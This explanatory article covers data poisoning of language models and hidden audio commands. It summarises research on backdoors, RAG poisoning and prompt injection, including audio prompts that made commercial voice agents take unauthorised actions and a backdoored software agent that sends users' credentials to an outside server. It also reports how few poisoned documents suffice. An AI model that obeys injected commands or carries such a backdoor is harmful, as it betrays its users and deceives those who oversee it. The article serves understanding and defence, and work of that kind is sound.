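# Data poisoning of AI systems and hidden commands in audio

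## How training data, retrieved text and sound reach a model

Data poisoning means adding or altering data that an AI system will learn from or look up, in order to change what the system produces. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated detection signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters. Hidden audio commands are instructions that an attacker hides in a recording. A model that accepts sound acts on them, often while the person listening hears nothing unusual. Both kinds of attack work because AI systems take in a lot of material from people their developers don't know.

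The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that continue text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers that are set during training. During pretraining, the model processes real text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. It does this by lowering the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). This sum has no term for whether the text is true, so a page written to mislead changes the parameters by the same rule as any other page.

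### From the web to a finished model

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot trace the path from web page to product. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and code for every stage. They started with 9.67 billion web documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web snapshots, and kept 3.15 billion. Those documents supply 76.1% of the tokens in the pretraining mix, and the rest come from academic PDFs, code and other sources. This proportion seems fairly typical of open models. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a much smaller training run, reports that roughly 80% of its 450 billion tokens came from the web.

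Before training, developers curate the crawled text and discard most of it. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a data set drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact duplicates cut it from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a block list of spam and adult sites cut it to 39.1 billion. Other developers add small language models as filters. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, has a classifier for prohibited content and another filter for leftover advertisements and navigation bars. These steps target repetition, junk and banned material, so there is little reason to expect them to catch a false article that is fluent and original. Developers also rely on one another's filtering. The OPEN-1B team relied on the quality checks of the data sets it combined and did not filter them again, so a bad document that is missed once can end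 up in several models.

Pretraining on the curated text is the first and by far the largest stage. For Olmo 3, it used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A shorter stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and then another 50 or 100 billion to train the model on long documents. The resulting base model continues text competently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a usable one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the good ones.

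The later stages of training use far less data, and different people supply it. Anyone with a website can write something that a crawler may collect, but fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They think an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but say the feasibility of this has been studied much less than that of tampering with the public web.

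### What arrives at the time of use

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so new information has to come in with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to supply it. The system searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files or the open web, for passages that match the user's question, and gives them to the model along with the question. If someone asks a financial assistant for a firm's quarterly income, the system fetches the earnings announcement and the model answers from that. The operator can update the system by changing a document, without retraining the model, but anyone else who can change the document can also influence the system's answers.

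The developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with how databases work. A database engine distinguishes commands from stored data, and a properly written query guarantees that it will never run the data as a command. Inside a language model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions and can label outside material. Both measures make the model less likely to follow commands in that material, but they can't guarantee that it won't.

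Sound reaches a model in one of two ways. Earlier voice assistants transcribed speech and passed the transcript to a language model. An audio-language model converts the sound directly into audio tokens or numerical features, which are placed alongside the text. Designs vary, and some attacks depend on the differences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, note that a recording can be material for the model to analyse, a spoken request from the user, or both at once. Models can therefore confuse data with instructions in sound, as they can in text. A suspicious user also cannot inspect a waveform by eye the way they could read through a document.

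### Telling the attacks apart

Security writers use the names of these attacks loosely, but most of the attacks can be told apart by when the attacker acts, what the attacker can tamper with, and whether the model's parameters change as a result.

| Term | When the attacker acts | What the attacker touches | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (training) | Before or during training | Documents or examples the model learns from | Yes |
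| Data poisoning (retrieval) | Usually after training | Documents the system looks up | No |
| Backdoor | During training; the effect waits for a trigger | Training data, or the model itself | Yes |
| Prompt injection | At the time of use | Material from a third party that the model processes | No |
| Jailbreak | At the time of use | The attacker's own request | No |
| Adversarial perturbation | Usually at the time of use | Fine detail of an input | No |

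A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. Poisoning is one way to install it. The trigger can be a word or a sound, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, prefer to treat triggers as conditional patterns, since researchers have also made them from long templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about systems that classify and predict, say that a backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the later input. That holds when the trigger is a secret pattern that only the attacker knows. If the trigger is a topic, an ordinary user who asks about it will activate the backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

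In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions need not be visible to people as long as the model parses them, according to *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and tries to get past the developer's restrictions on the model's answers. Some authors, including Chen and colleagues, class jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection and call the third-party kind "indirect". A jailbreaker writes the whole request and has nobody to hide from, whereas a third-party attacker controls only one document or recording, cannot know what the user will ask, and has to avoid attracting the user's attention.

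An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model respond as the attacker wants. The term is slightly different in kind from the others because it describes how someone made the input, not its purpose. An attacker can use the same technique for a jailbreak or to deliver an injected command.

Sources disagree about how far the term "poisoning" extends. Vassilev and colleagues confine it to the training stage. They classify the poisoning of a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection, since in both cases the attacker controls something the model will read at the time of use. Li and colleagues restrict their survey of fine-tuning attacks to cases where parameters change, which excludes retrieved content. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) is broader and includes tampering with embedding data, the numerical form in which many retrieval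 systems store their text. The broad sense seems more useful here, because somebody who plants a false document is doing much the same thing whether a training run or a search tool picks it up, and may not know which it will be. However, it obscures a difference in repair. An operator who finds a poisoned document in a retrieval store can delete it, but deleting a document from a training set doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

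### Hard cases

If a model learns an honest mistake from an encyclopedia, that is not poisoning, because nobody meant to change the model's output. The same sentence would be poisoning if a vandal had inserted it to mislead models, so a detector that has only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. The honest mistake may still have a worse effect than many deliberate lies, since developers tend to favour sources like encyclopedias. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), curation begins by weighting the mixture towards Wikipedia, books and similar material.

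A satirical page that a model quotes as fact is a similar case. The writer was joking with human readers, and the error came from the system that fetched the page or the model that misread it. Reposting the joke as real news for AI systems to find would be poisoning.

If a search tool fetches a false page that someone planted for that purpose, this is poisoning. The model's parameters don't change, and the page contains claims rather than commands. The model still does what its user wants, which is to answer from its sources, but this source is false. This is not injection under the definitions above, although the NIST taxonomy would classify it that way.

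A document can also contain hidden instructions. In David C's example, a job applicant adds invisible text to a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate. The recruiter supplied the CV and the system looked nothing up, so this is purely injection. When a search tool or a RAG system retrieves a page with planted instructions, the attack is both poisoning and injection, because the attacker has corrupted a source that the system consults by planting commands in it. A rough way to separate the two effects is to remove the commands and ask again. If the answer is still wrong, false content caused at least part of the error. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that looks for instructions will miss a page that contains only false claims.

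In the last case, an employee uploads a meeting recording for transcription after an outsider has altered it to make the model do something other than transcribe it. Chen and colleagues call this auditory prompt injection. The employee is the victim and also unknowingly delivers the attack. If the employee had altered the file to get forbidden answers out of the model, the same signal would be a jailbreak. If the outsider had only changed a spoken figure from "fifty" to "fifteen", the recording would be an ordinary forgery, which would fool a human typist just as well.

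### Threat models and success rates

Whether an experimental result should worry anyone depends on its threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples at will and wants the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a recording but can neither see nor influence what the user asks about it.

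An attacker who can send inputs to a model may or may not know how it works inside. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at what comes back. (Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, as full knowledge that includes the training data, and call the many intermediate cases gray-box.) Keeping a commercial model's parameters secret does not fully protect it, because an attack prepared on one model can sometimes work on another, which is called transfer. Chen and colleagues prepared their audio with full access to the parameters of openly available models, then used it to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure take unauthorised actions. Transfer was easier here because companies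 often publish the parameters of their models or of closely related ones. A model with no closely related public model may well be harder to attack.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the intended behaviour occurs. This rate means little unless the reader knows how success was scored. In their audio experiments, Chen and colleagues scored it in two ways: whether the attacker's target text appeared word for word in the output, and whether the model then behaved as intended, as judged by three other language models. The two rates can differ. When the goal was to spread false information, two of the models tested scored somewhat lower on behaviour because they tended to repeat the planted falsehood and then correct it. For the misuse of tools, such as sending an email, the researchers multiplied three proportions: how often the model called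 the tool, how often the call was well formed, and how often it ran with the right details. With 90% at each step, the overall rate would be about 73%.

Attack success rate alone cannot show that a model has a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained one model to switch from English to German when it met a trigger, but a model that always wrote German would also score perfectly on that test without having a backdoor. So they also measured how often the model stayed in English with no trigger present (clean accuracy) and with a similar-looking but different string (near-trigger accuracy). Their success rates apply only when the poison is already in the training data. A rate of 90% in such an experiment is the chance that the backdoor then fires, and does not account for the chance that the attacker gets the poison into the data.

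## What poisoned training data does to a model

The effect of poisoned training data depends on what the attacker designed it to do. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, surveyed more than 100 papers on poisoning, most of them about image classifiers, and sorted the attacks by three aims. A fourth aim is possible with language models, which is to make the model learn a false claim and repeat it.

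### Four aims

The bluntest aim is general degradation, where the attacker wants the model to do worse on everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning. It is hard to achieve against large neural networks. The attacks that Cinà and colleagues reviewed had to alter a high fraction of the training set, and the reviewers thought it unclear whether such attacks could work in practice. General degradation is also easy to notice, since a developer who tests the model before release will see the poor scores. (An attack called sponge poisoning avoids this by making the model slower instead of less accurate.)

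The attacker may instead want an error on a chosen input without changing the model's other behaviour. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a road-sign classifier that misreads one particular stop sign as a speed limit and gets the others right. The attacker does not alter that sign, whereas a backdoor makes the classifier misread any stop sign that carries the trigger, so somebody has to put the trigger there.

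The fourth aim is to give the model a false belief that it expresses without a trigger. The model learns a false claim, such as that a useless compound cures cancer, and may repeat it to anyone who raises the subject. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) calls this semantic poisoning. "Belief" here means only that the model tends to produce the false claim rather than the true one.

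Some attacks don't fit neatly under one of these aims. Abbas and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions plus a few examples that paired prompts in African American Vernacular English with toxic, stereotyped replies. When 1% of the examples were poisoned, a model with one billion parameters gave markedly more toxic replies to prompts in that dialect, while its replies to the same prompts in standard American English changed comparatively little. This is a backdoor because the dialect acts as the trigger, but it also makes the model worse for the many people who write in that dialect.

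A change in a model's behavior that doesn't depend on a trigger may happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

### The attacker's problem

All four aims fit one formal statement. Let D be the clean training data, P the set of poisoned items, and n the largest number of items the attacker can place. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the training loss L on the clean and poisoned data together:

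θ(P) = arg min over θ of L(θ; D ∪ P)

The attacker cannot set θ and can only choose P. The problem is therefore to

choose P, with |P| ≤ n, so as to minimise A(θ(P))

where A is a score that is low when the model behaves as the attacker wants. Cinà and colleagues write the first three aims in essentially this form, and a changed belief fits it too.

| Aim | A is low when |
|---|---|
| General degradation | The model makes many errors on ordinary inputs |
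| Error on a chosen input | The model gives the attacker's answer on that input and correct answers elsewhere |
| Backdoor | The model gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present and correct answers otherwise |
| Changed belief | The model finds the false claim more probable than the true one, across many wordings of the question |

This problem has two levels because each choice of P leads to a different trained model. To score one candidate P exactly, the attacker would have to run the whole training process on it, which is infeasible for a large language model. Some attackers prepare the poison on a smaller model of their own and rely on its effect transferring to the target model. Researchers who study false beliefs mostly skip the optimisation and write documents that assert the claim. A better choice of documents might have a larger effect, so their results don't show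 the worst that n documents could do.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a model small enough to analyse mathematically. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If one training point moves slightly, the best boundary usually moves slightly too, by an amount the attacker can calculate. They trained the model on 100 images of two handwritten digits and added one mislabelled image, then adjusted its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the model's errors. In the runs they show, this single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. To study the worst case, they assumed that the attacker knows all the training data, which they concede is generally unrealistic.

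*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoors in neural networks by copying some training images, adding a small mark to the copies and changing their labels. The resulting road-sign detector classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. With two of the three marks tested, average accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of the original 90.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. The third mark lowered average accuracy to 87.1% and accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer of the model might have noticed.

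### A spam filter by hand

Spam filters were among the earliest targets of data poisoning. A common type of filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail, and treats the ratio of the two rates as evidence. If a word appears in 40 of 1,000 spam messages and 2 of 1,000 legitimate ones, the rates are 4% and 0.2%, so the word counts 20 to 1 in favour of spam. With no other evidence, the filter would give a new message containing the word a 95% probability of being spam, because 40 of the 42 earlier messages with that word were spam.

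The attacker now adds 100 messages containing the word to the training data, all labelled legitimate. The word is then in 102 of 1,100 legitimate messages, or 9.3%, and the ratio falls from 20 to about 0.43. The word has become evidence that a message is legitimate, and the probability that a message containing it is spam drops to 28% (40 of 142). The poisoned messages are a little under 5% of the 2,100 training messages. Forty of them would have been enough to make the word neutral.

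This attack depends on false labels, which an attacker often can't set. The attacker might instead send harmless messages that contain the word and hope that people keep them. Another option is to reverse the attack and put ordinary words into spam. Users correctly label these messages as spam, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail that uses the same words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment of this kind by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, which is older than any attack in NIST's history of the subject. They added common English words to spam and measured precision, the share of messages classed as spam that really were spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

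In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues later made a widely used filter useless while controlling only 1% of its training messages. They also devised a focused attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

### Why a rare trigger is easier to teach than a false fact

In the spam example, the attacker had to outweigh 40 genuine spam messages. If the word were ten times as common, in 400 of 1,000 spam messages and 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones, the ratio would still be 20 to 1, but neutralising it would take about 630 poisoned messages instead of 40. An invented word, which appears in no earlier messages, needs hardly any poisoned ones. Filters of this type usually add one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so five messages labelled legitimate would make the invented word count about 6 to 1 in favour of legitimate mail.

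Something similar holds for language models. Suppose that, after a certain opening such as "The capital of France is", the training data continue with the true answer m times and with a false one k times. If the model gives the false answer probability q and the true answer 1 − q, these passages add the following to the training loss:

−k log q − m log(1 − q)

If a prompt is followed by the attacker's text in k training documents and by other text in m documents, the training loss on that prompt is smallest when the model gives the attacker's text a probability of q = k / (k + m). For a trigger that occurs nowhere else, m is zero, so the best value of q is 1 however few poisoned documents there are. For a fact that the corpus states correctly 10,000 times, 250 false statements raise q to only 2.4%, whereas Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor with about that many poisoned documents.

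In BadNets, Gu and colleagues trained a network with a backdoor that made it mislabel handwritten digits carrying a certain mark. They put the mark in a corner that was dark in every clean image, so no clean example paired it with a correct label. The network developed separate filters for detecting the mark, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

The formula is only a rough guide, because a real model doesn't keep a separate tally for every opening. What it learns from one sentence affects its response to similar ones, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and recent examples can count for more than old ones. Still, the formula suggests that false claims about obscure subjects should be easier to teach than false claims about Paris. If the web has only a handful of pages on a small company or a new drug, a false claim about it has almost as few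 conflicting examples in the training data as a trigger does.

### Medical falsehoods in a large corpus

Among studies of poisoning without a trigger, the closest to real pretraining is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), in which Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training set. The set was The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, according to NYU Langone, the team's hospital system. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

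TechSpot reports that at the same poison rate, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. This is compatible with the other figure, which is an increase rather than a total. A model trained on clean data also gets some medical questions wrong, so the poison cannot have caused all of the errors.

The false articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens, but they must have made up a far higher share of the text about vaccines, because most of the other 99.999% was unrelated to the subject. That higher share is the one that affects what the model learns about vaccines, since unrelated text does not contradict the false articles.

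The same reasoning applies to the team's estimate that a similar attack on Meta's Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. The estimate assumes that the number of articles must grow in proportion to the corpus. That seems sensible for a false belief, since a corpus twenty times larger probably contains about twenty times as much accurate text on vaccines. It would be a poor assumption for a backdoor, because the extra text doesn't compete with the trigger.

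*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the damage did not change the poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks. A benchmark that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one topic, so a model can get much worse on vaccines with little effect on its average score. The team proposed checking a model's answers against a graph of established medical relationships instead.

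A 2024 paper by Han, Nebelung and colleagues, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, is easily mistaken for this one. It inserted false medical facts by directly editing 1.1% of a model's parameters rather than by poisoning its training data, so an attacker would need to have the model itself.

### Overturning what a model already knows

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026; first released in October 2025) varied the balance between true and false statements in training text. The study took four finished models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them further using only text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one. For example, the fastest animal was either the cheetah or the tiger. The text presented both versions in the style of news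 stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic prose.

They measured a belief as the difference

log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

and counted it as flipped when this was negative. They also classified the models' written answers. When 10% of the training items were false, the models gave the poisoned answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, the figure was 27–33%. It passed 55% only when 90% or all of the items were false, and peaked at about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract attaches "over 55%" to poisoning of 50–100%, which is looser than the results allow.) Typically another 25–35% of answers matched neither version, and this share changed little as the poison increased. The models mostly moved from the right answer to the planted one and did not become much more uncertain.

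Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This is difficult to reconcile with the formula for competing evidence, because the original training data must have stated the common facts far more often. Part of the explanation may be that the only true statements in the new training were those the researchers mixed in. That would remove the protection that common facts normally have, but it would not explain why they became more vulnerable than specialised ones.

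A model's beliefs held for a long stretch of training and then flipped quickly. When all the text was false, the shift became visible after roughly 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Up to about 300 steps, models that gave a false answer could also justify it fluently. After 1,000 steps, they still gave false answers, but their justifications broke down into fragments and repetition. The most heavily trained models' scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply, much further than in a control without poison, while most scores on tests of truthfulness and alignment showed no significant change.

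### From false answers to false decisions

Churina and colleagues define a belief as a preference between two answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu asked whether such a preference predicts what a model does when a task depends on the fact. They further trained eight open models on statements that gave 11 countries the wrong capital, 1,000 per country. For each poisoned model, they also trained a control on the same data with true statements in place of the false ones.

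The task was a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the country's real capital and the planted capital. The model did not see the board. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule then picked the city that best fitted the answers. The rule would still pick the right city if any one answer was wrong. Because the rule never changed, any difference in the choices had to come from the model's answers.

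| Model (billions of parameters) | False capital, asked directly | False capital in the game: control → poisoned | Correct capital in the game: control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
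| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear (48) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When researchers directly compared the probabilities the models gave the two capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8–100% of cases. In the game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. The rule's tolerance for errors explains some of this gap, but the individual answers already showed it. When a question separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, against 27–29% for models trained on true statements. This model seems to have learned to complete a sentence about the capital without reliably applying the same claim to a question in a different form.

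The direct answers do fit the counting formula quite well. In the runs with the two smallest models, 465 true statements per country stayed in the data. With 1,000 false statements against them, the models preferred the false capital essentially every time. With 500, the counts were almost even, and each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

Those 15 cases would pass a factual check, but the false training still affected decisions in them. They accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model's choice changed from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the next size up. Between two models trained on true statements, such changes averaged only 3 and 1.5, respectively. The false training had moved the models' preferences close to reversing, which was enough to change some choices even though the direct answers were still right.

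The poison also caused errors that nobody had planted. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, while its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3. A mixture of true and false answers can make the rule give a third city. Looking only for the planted falsehood would miss more than half of the loss.

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a small Qwen model by training it on the correct facts. Where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected model preferred the right capital in 96.4–100% of comparisons on direct questions. But it chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Models that had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same corrective training. Where the falsehoods had been added alongside the truth, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The severe failure comes from three runs, so it may not be typical,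 but it shows that a corrected model can do well on direct questions and still fail in the games.

A model's answer to a direct question therefore does not show whether its later decisions are unaffected or mostly wrong. To find out, a tester has to give the model tasks that use the fact, then compare its results with those of a model that had the same amount of truthful training. The comparison is needed because further training does damage even when the data is truthful. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, one Qwen model scored 4.39 points lower after the false training than before it, but only 0.31 points lower than the truthfully trained model, a difference that could easily be chance.

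### A story that outlasts its number

False capitals are artificial, so Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had in fact reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 were charged with deliberately lighting fires and some received only cautions. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. They repeated each kind of training three times and asked each resulting model 12 questions.

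Of the model's 36 answers after training on the false posts, 15 stated that police had made arrests for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The effect of the false posts varied a lot between the three runs, with 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that didn't mention arson, so a user could ask for a short briefing on the fires and receive the false story.

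Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, and others mentioned 13 or 133 arrests, so searching the answers for "183" would miss most of the false accounts. To find out whether the number or the wording of the posts led to the false claims, the researchers varied each separately. Passages that mentioned arson arrests led to false arrest claims in 58.3% of answers when they used the correct figure of 24, and in 66.7% when they used 183. Passages that used 183 but referred to charges instead of arrests led to no false arrest claims, although the models often repeated the number.

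Models trained on the corrected posts still gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as those trained on the false ones (17 of 36). They had mostly learned the right relationship between people and charges, but with the wrong number. A small model can therefore be wrong about a recent event even if no one has poisoned it.

Falsehoods were much more concentrated in these experiments than they are likely to be in a web-scale corpus. In the detailed capital runs, false documents made up about 35% of the tokens at the higher dose. In *Layer of Truth*, they made up as much as 100% of the training text. The bushfire posts were only 1.76% of the tokens, but that run used only 256,000 tokens, and pretraining can use trillions. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia, a target in earlier work, supplies only 0.067% of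 the documents in a modern pretraining corpus.

The results are therefore more relevant to a developer who updates a finished model on a narrow collection of new documents than to one who trains a model from scratch on the web. In full pretraining, the model continues to train on true statements about a familiar fact as well as false ones, which should limit the damage. The medical study did use 100 billion tokens, and its effect was correspondingly modest. Topics with little accurate coverage would be much less protected, but none of these studies measured how much less.

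## How much poison is needed and whether it lasts

One hypothesis is that a poisoning attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the tokens must then supply a billion of them for every trillion the developer collects, and the developer can make the attack harder by adding clean text. A rival hypothesis is that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned documents, in which case extra clean text gives no protection, and a larger corpus may help the attacker by offering more places to plant the same number of documents.

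A backdoor is also of little use to an attacker if post-training removes it. The evidence on whether it does is more mixed than the evidence on how much poison is needed.

### From a share to a count

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining and follow the effects through post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put each model through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data. Three of their four attacks used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its confidential prompt or comply with harmful requests, depending on the attack. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model to favour certain products and get certain factual comparisons wrong.

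All the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted when the researchers cut the poison rate to 0.001% of tokens. But every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, and the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the absolute number mattered.

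Souly and colleagues separated them by increasing the training data with the size of the model. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

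To detect gibberish, the researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 documents make 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 is about 0.00016%. The same calculation for the smallest and largest models gives:

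| Poisoned documents | 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (168,000 tokens) | 0.0014% of tokens: failed | 0.00006% of tokens: failed |
| 250 (420,000 tokens) | 0.0035% of tokens: worked | 0.00016% of tokens: worked |

The share of poisoned documents in the training data did not decide the outcome. Using 250 poisoned documents in the largest model worked better than using 100 in the smallest, even though the share was almost nine times higher in the smallest.

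Model size and data grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have cancelled out the dilution and kept the required number constant by coincidence. The runs with half and double the data count against this, but they cover only a fourfold range. Experiments that kept the model fixed provide stronger evidence. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it the backdoor that switches from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% of training examples. Success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though at lower rates it had also seen far more clean text.

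The one exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when a batch contained many of them. Since the model is updated only once per batch, the researchers suspect that poisoning requires a certain number of updates on poisoned data as well as a certain number of poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning gave a similar picture. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned ones required. They also taught the language-switching backdoor to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 in total. The curve they fitted to these results was

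success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the size of the data set and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this curve, an attacker facing a hundred times as much data needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other curves could fit the same points, so the exact form shouldn't be taken too seriously.

The formula for competing evidence predicts that extra clean text won't weaken a rare trigger, but it also implies that one poisoned document would be enough, so it cannot explain why 100 poisoned documents failed. The minimum number needed must depend on how much a model learns in a limited number of updates, and it changes when the updates change. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, multiplying the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

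### Why 250 is not a universal number

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model that acts as a software agent so that, from a chosen date, it would send the user's credentials to an outside server while carrying out the user's request. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired in at least 90% of triggered conversations.

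No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more, installation became common. The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered more than their share of the data here too, but many more were needed than in the fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

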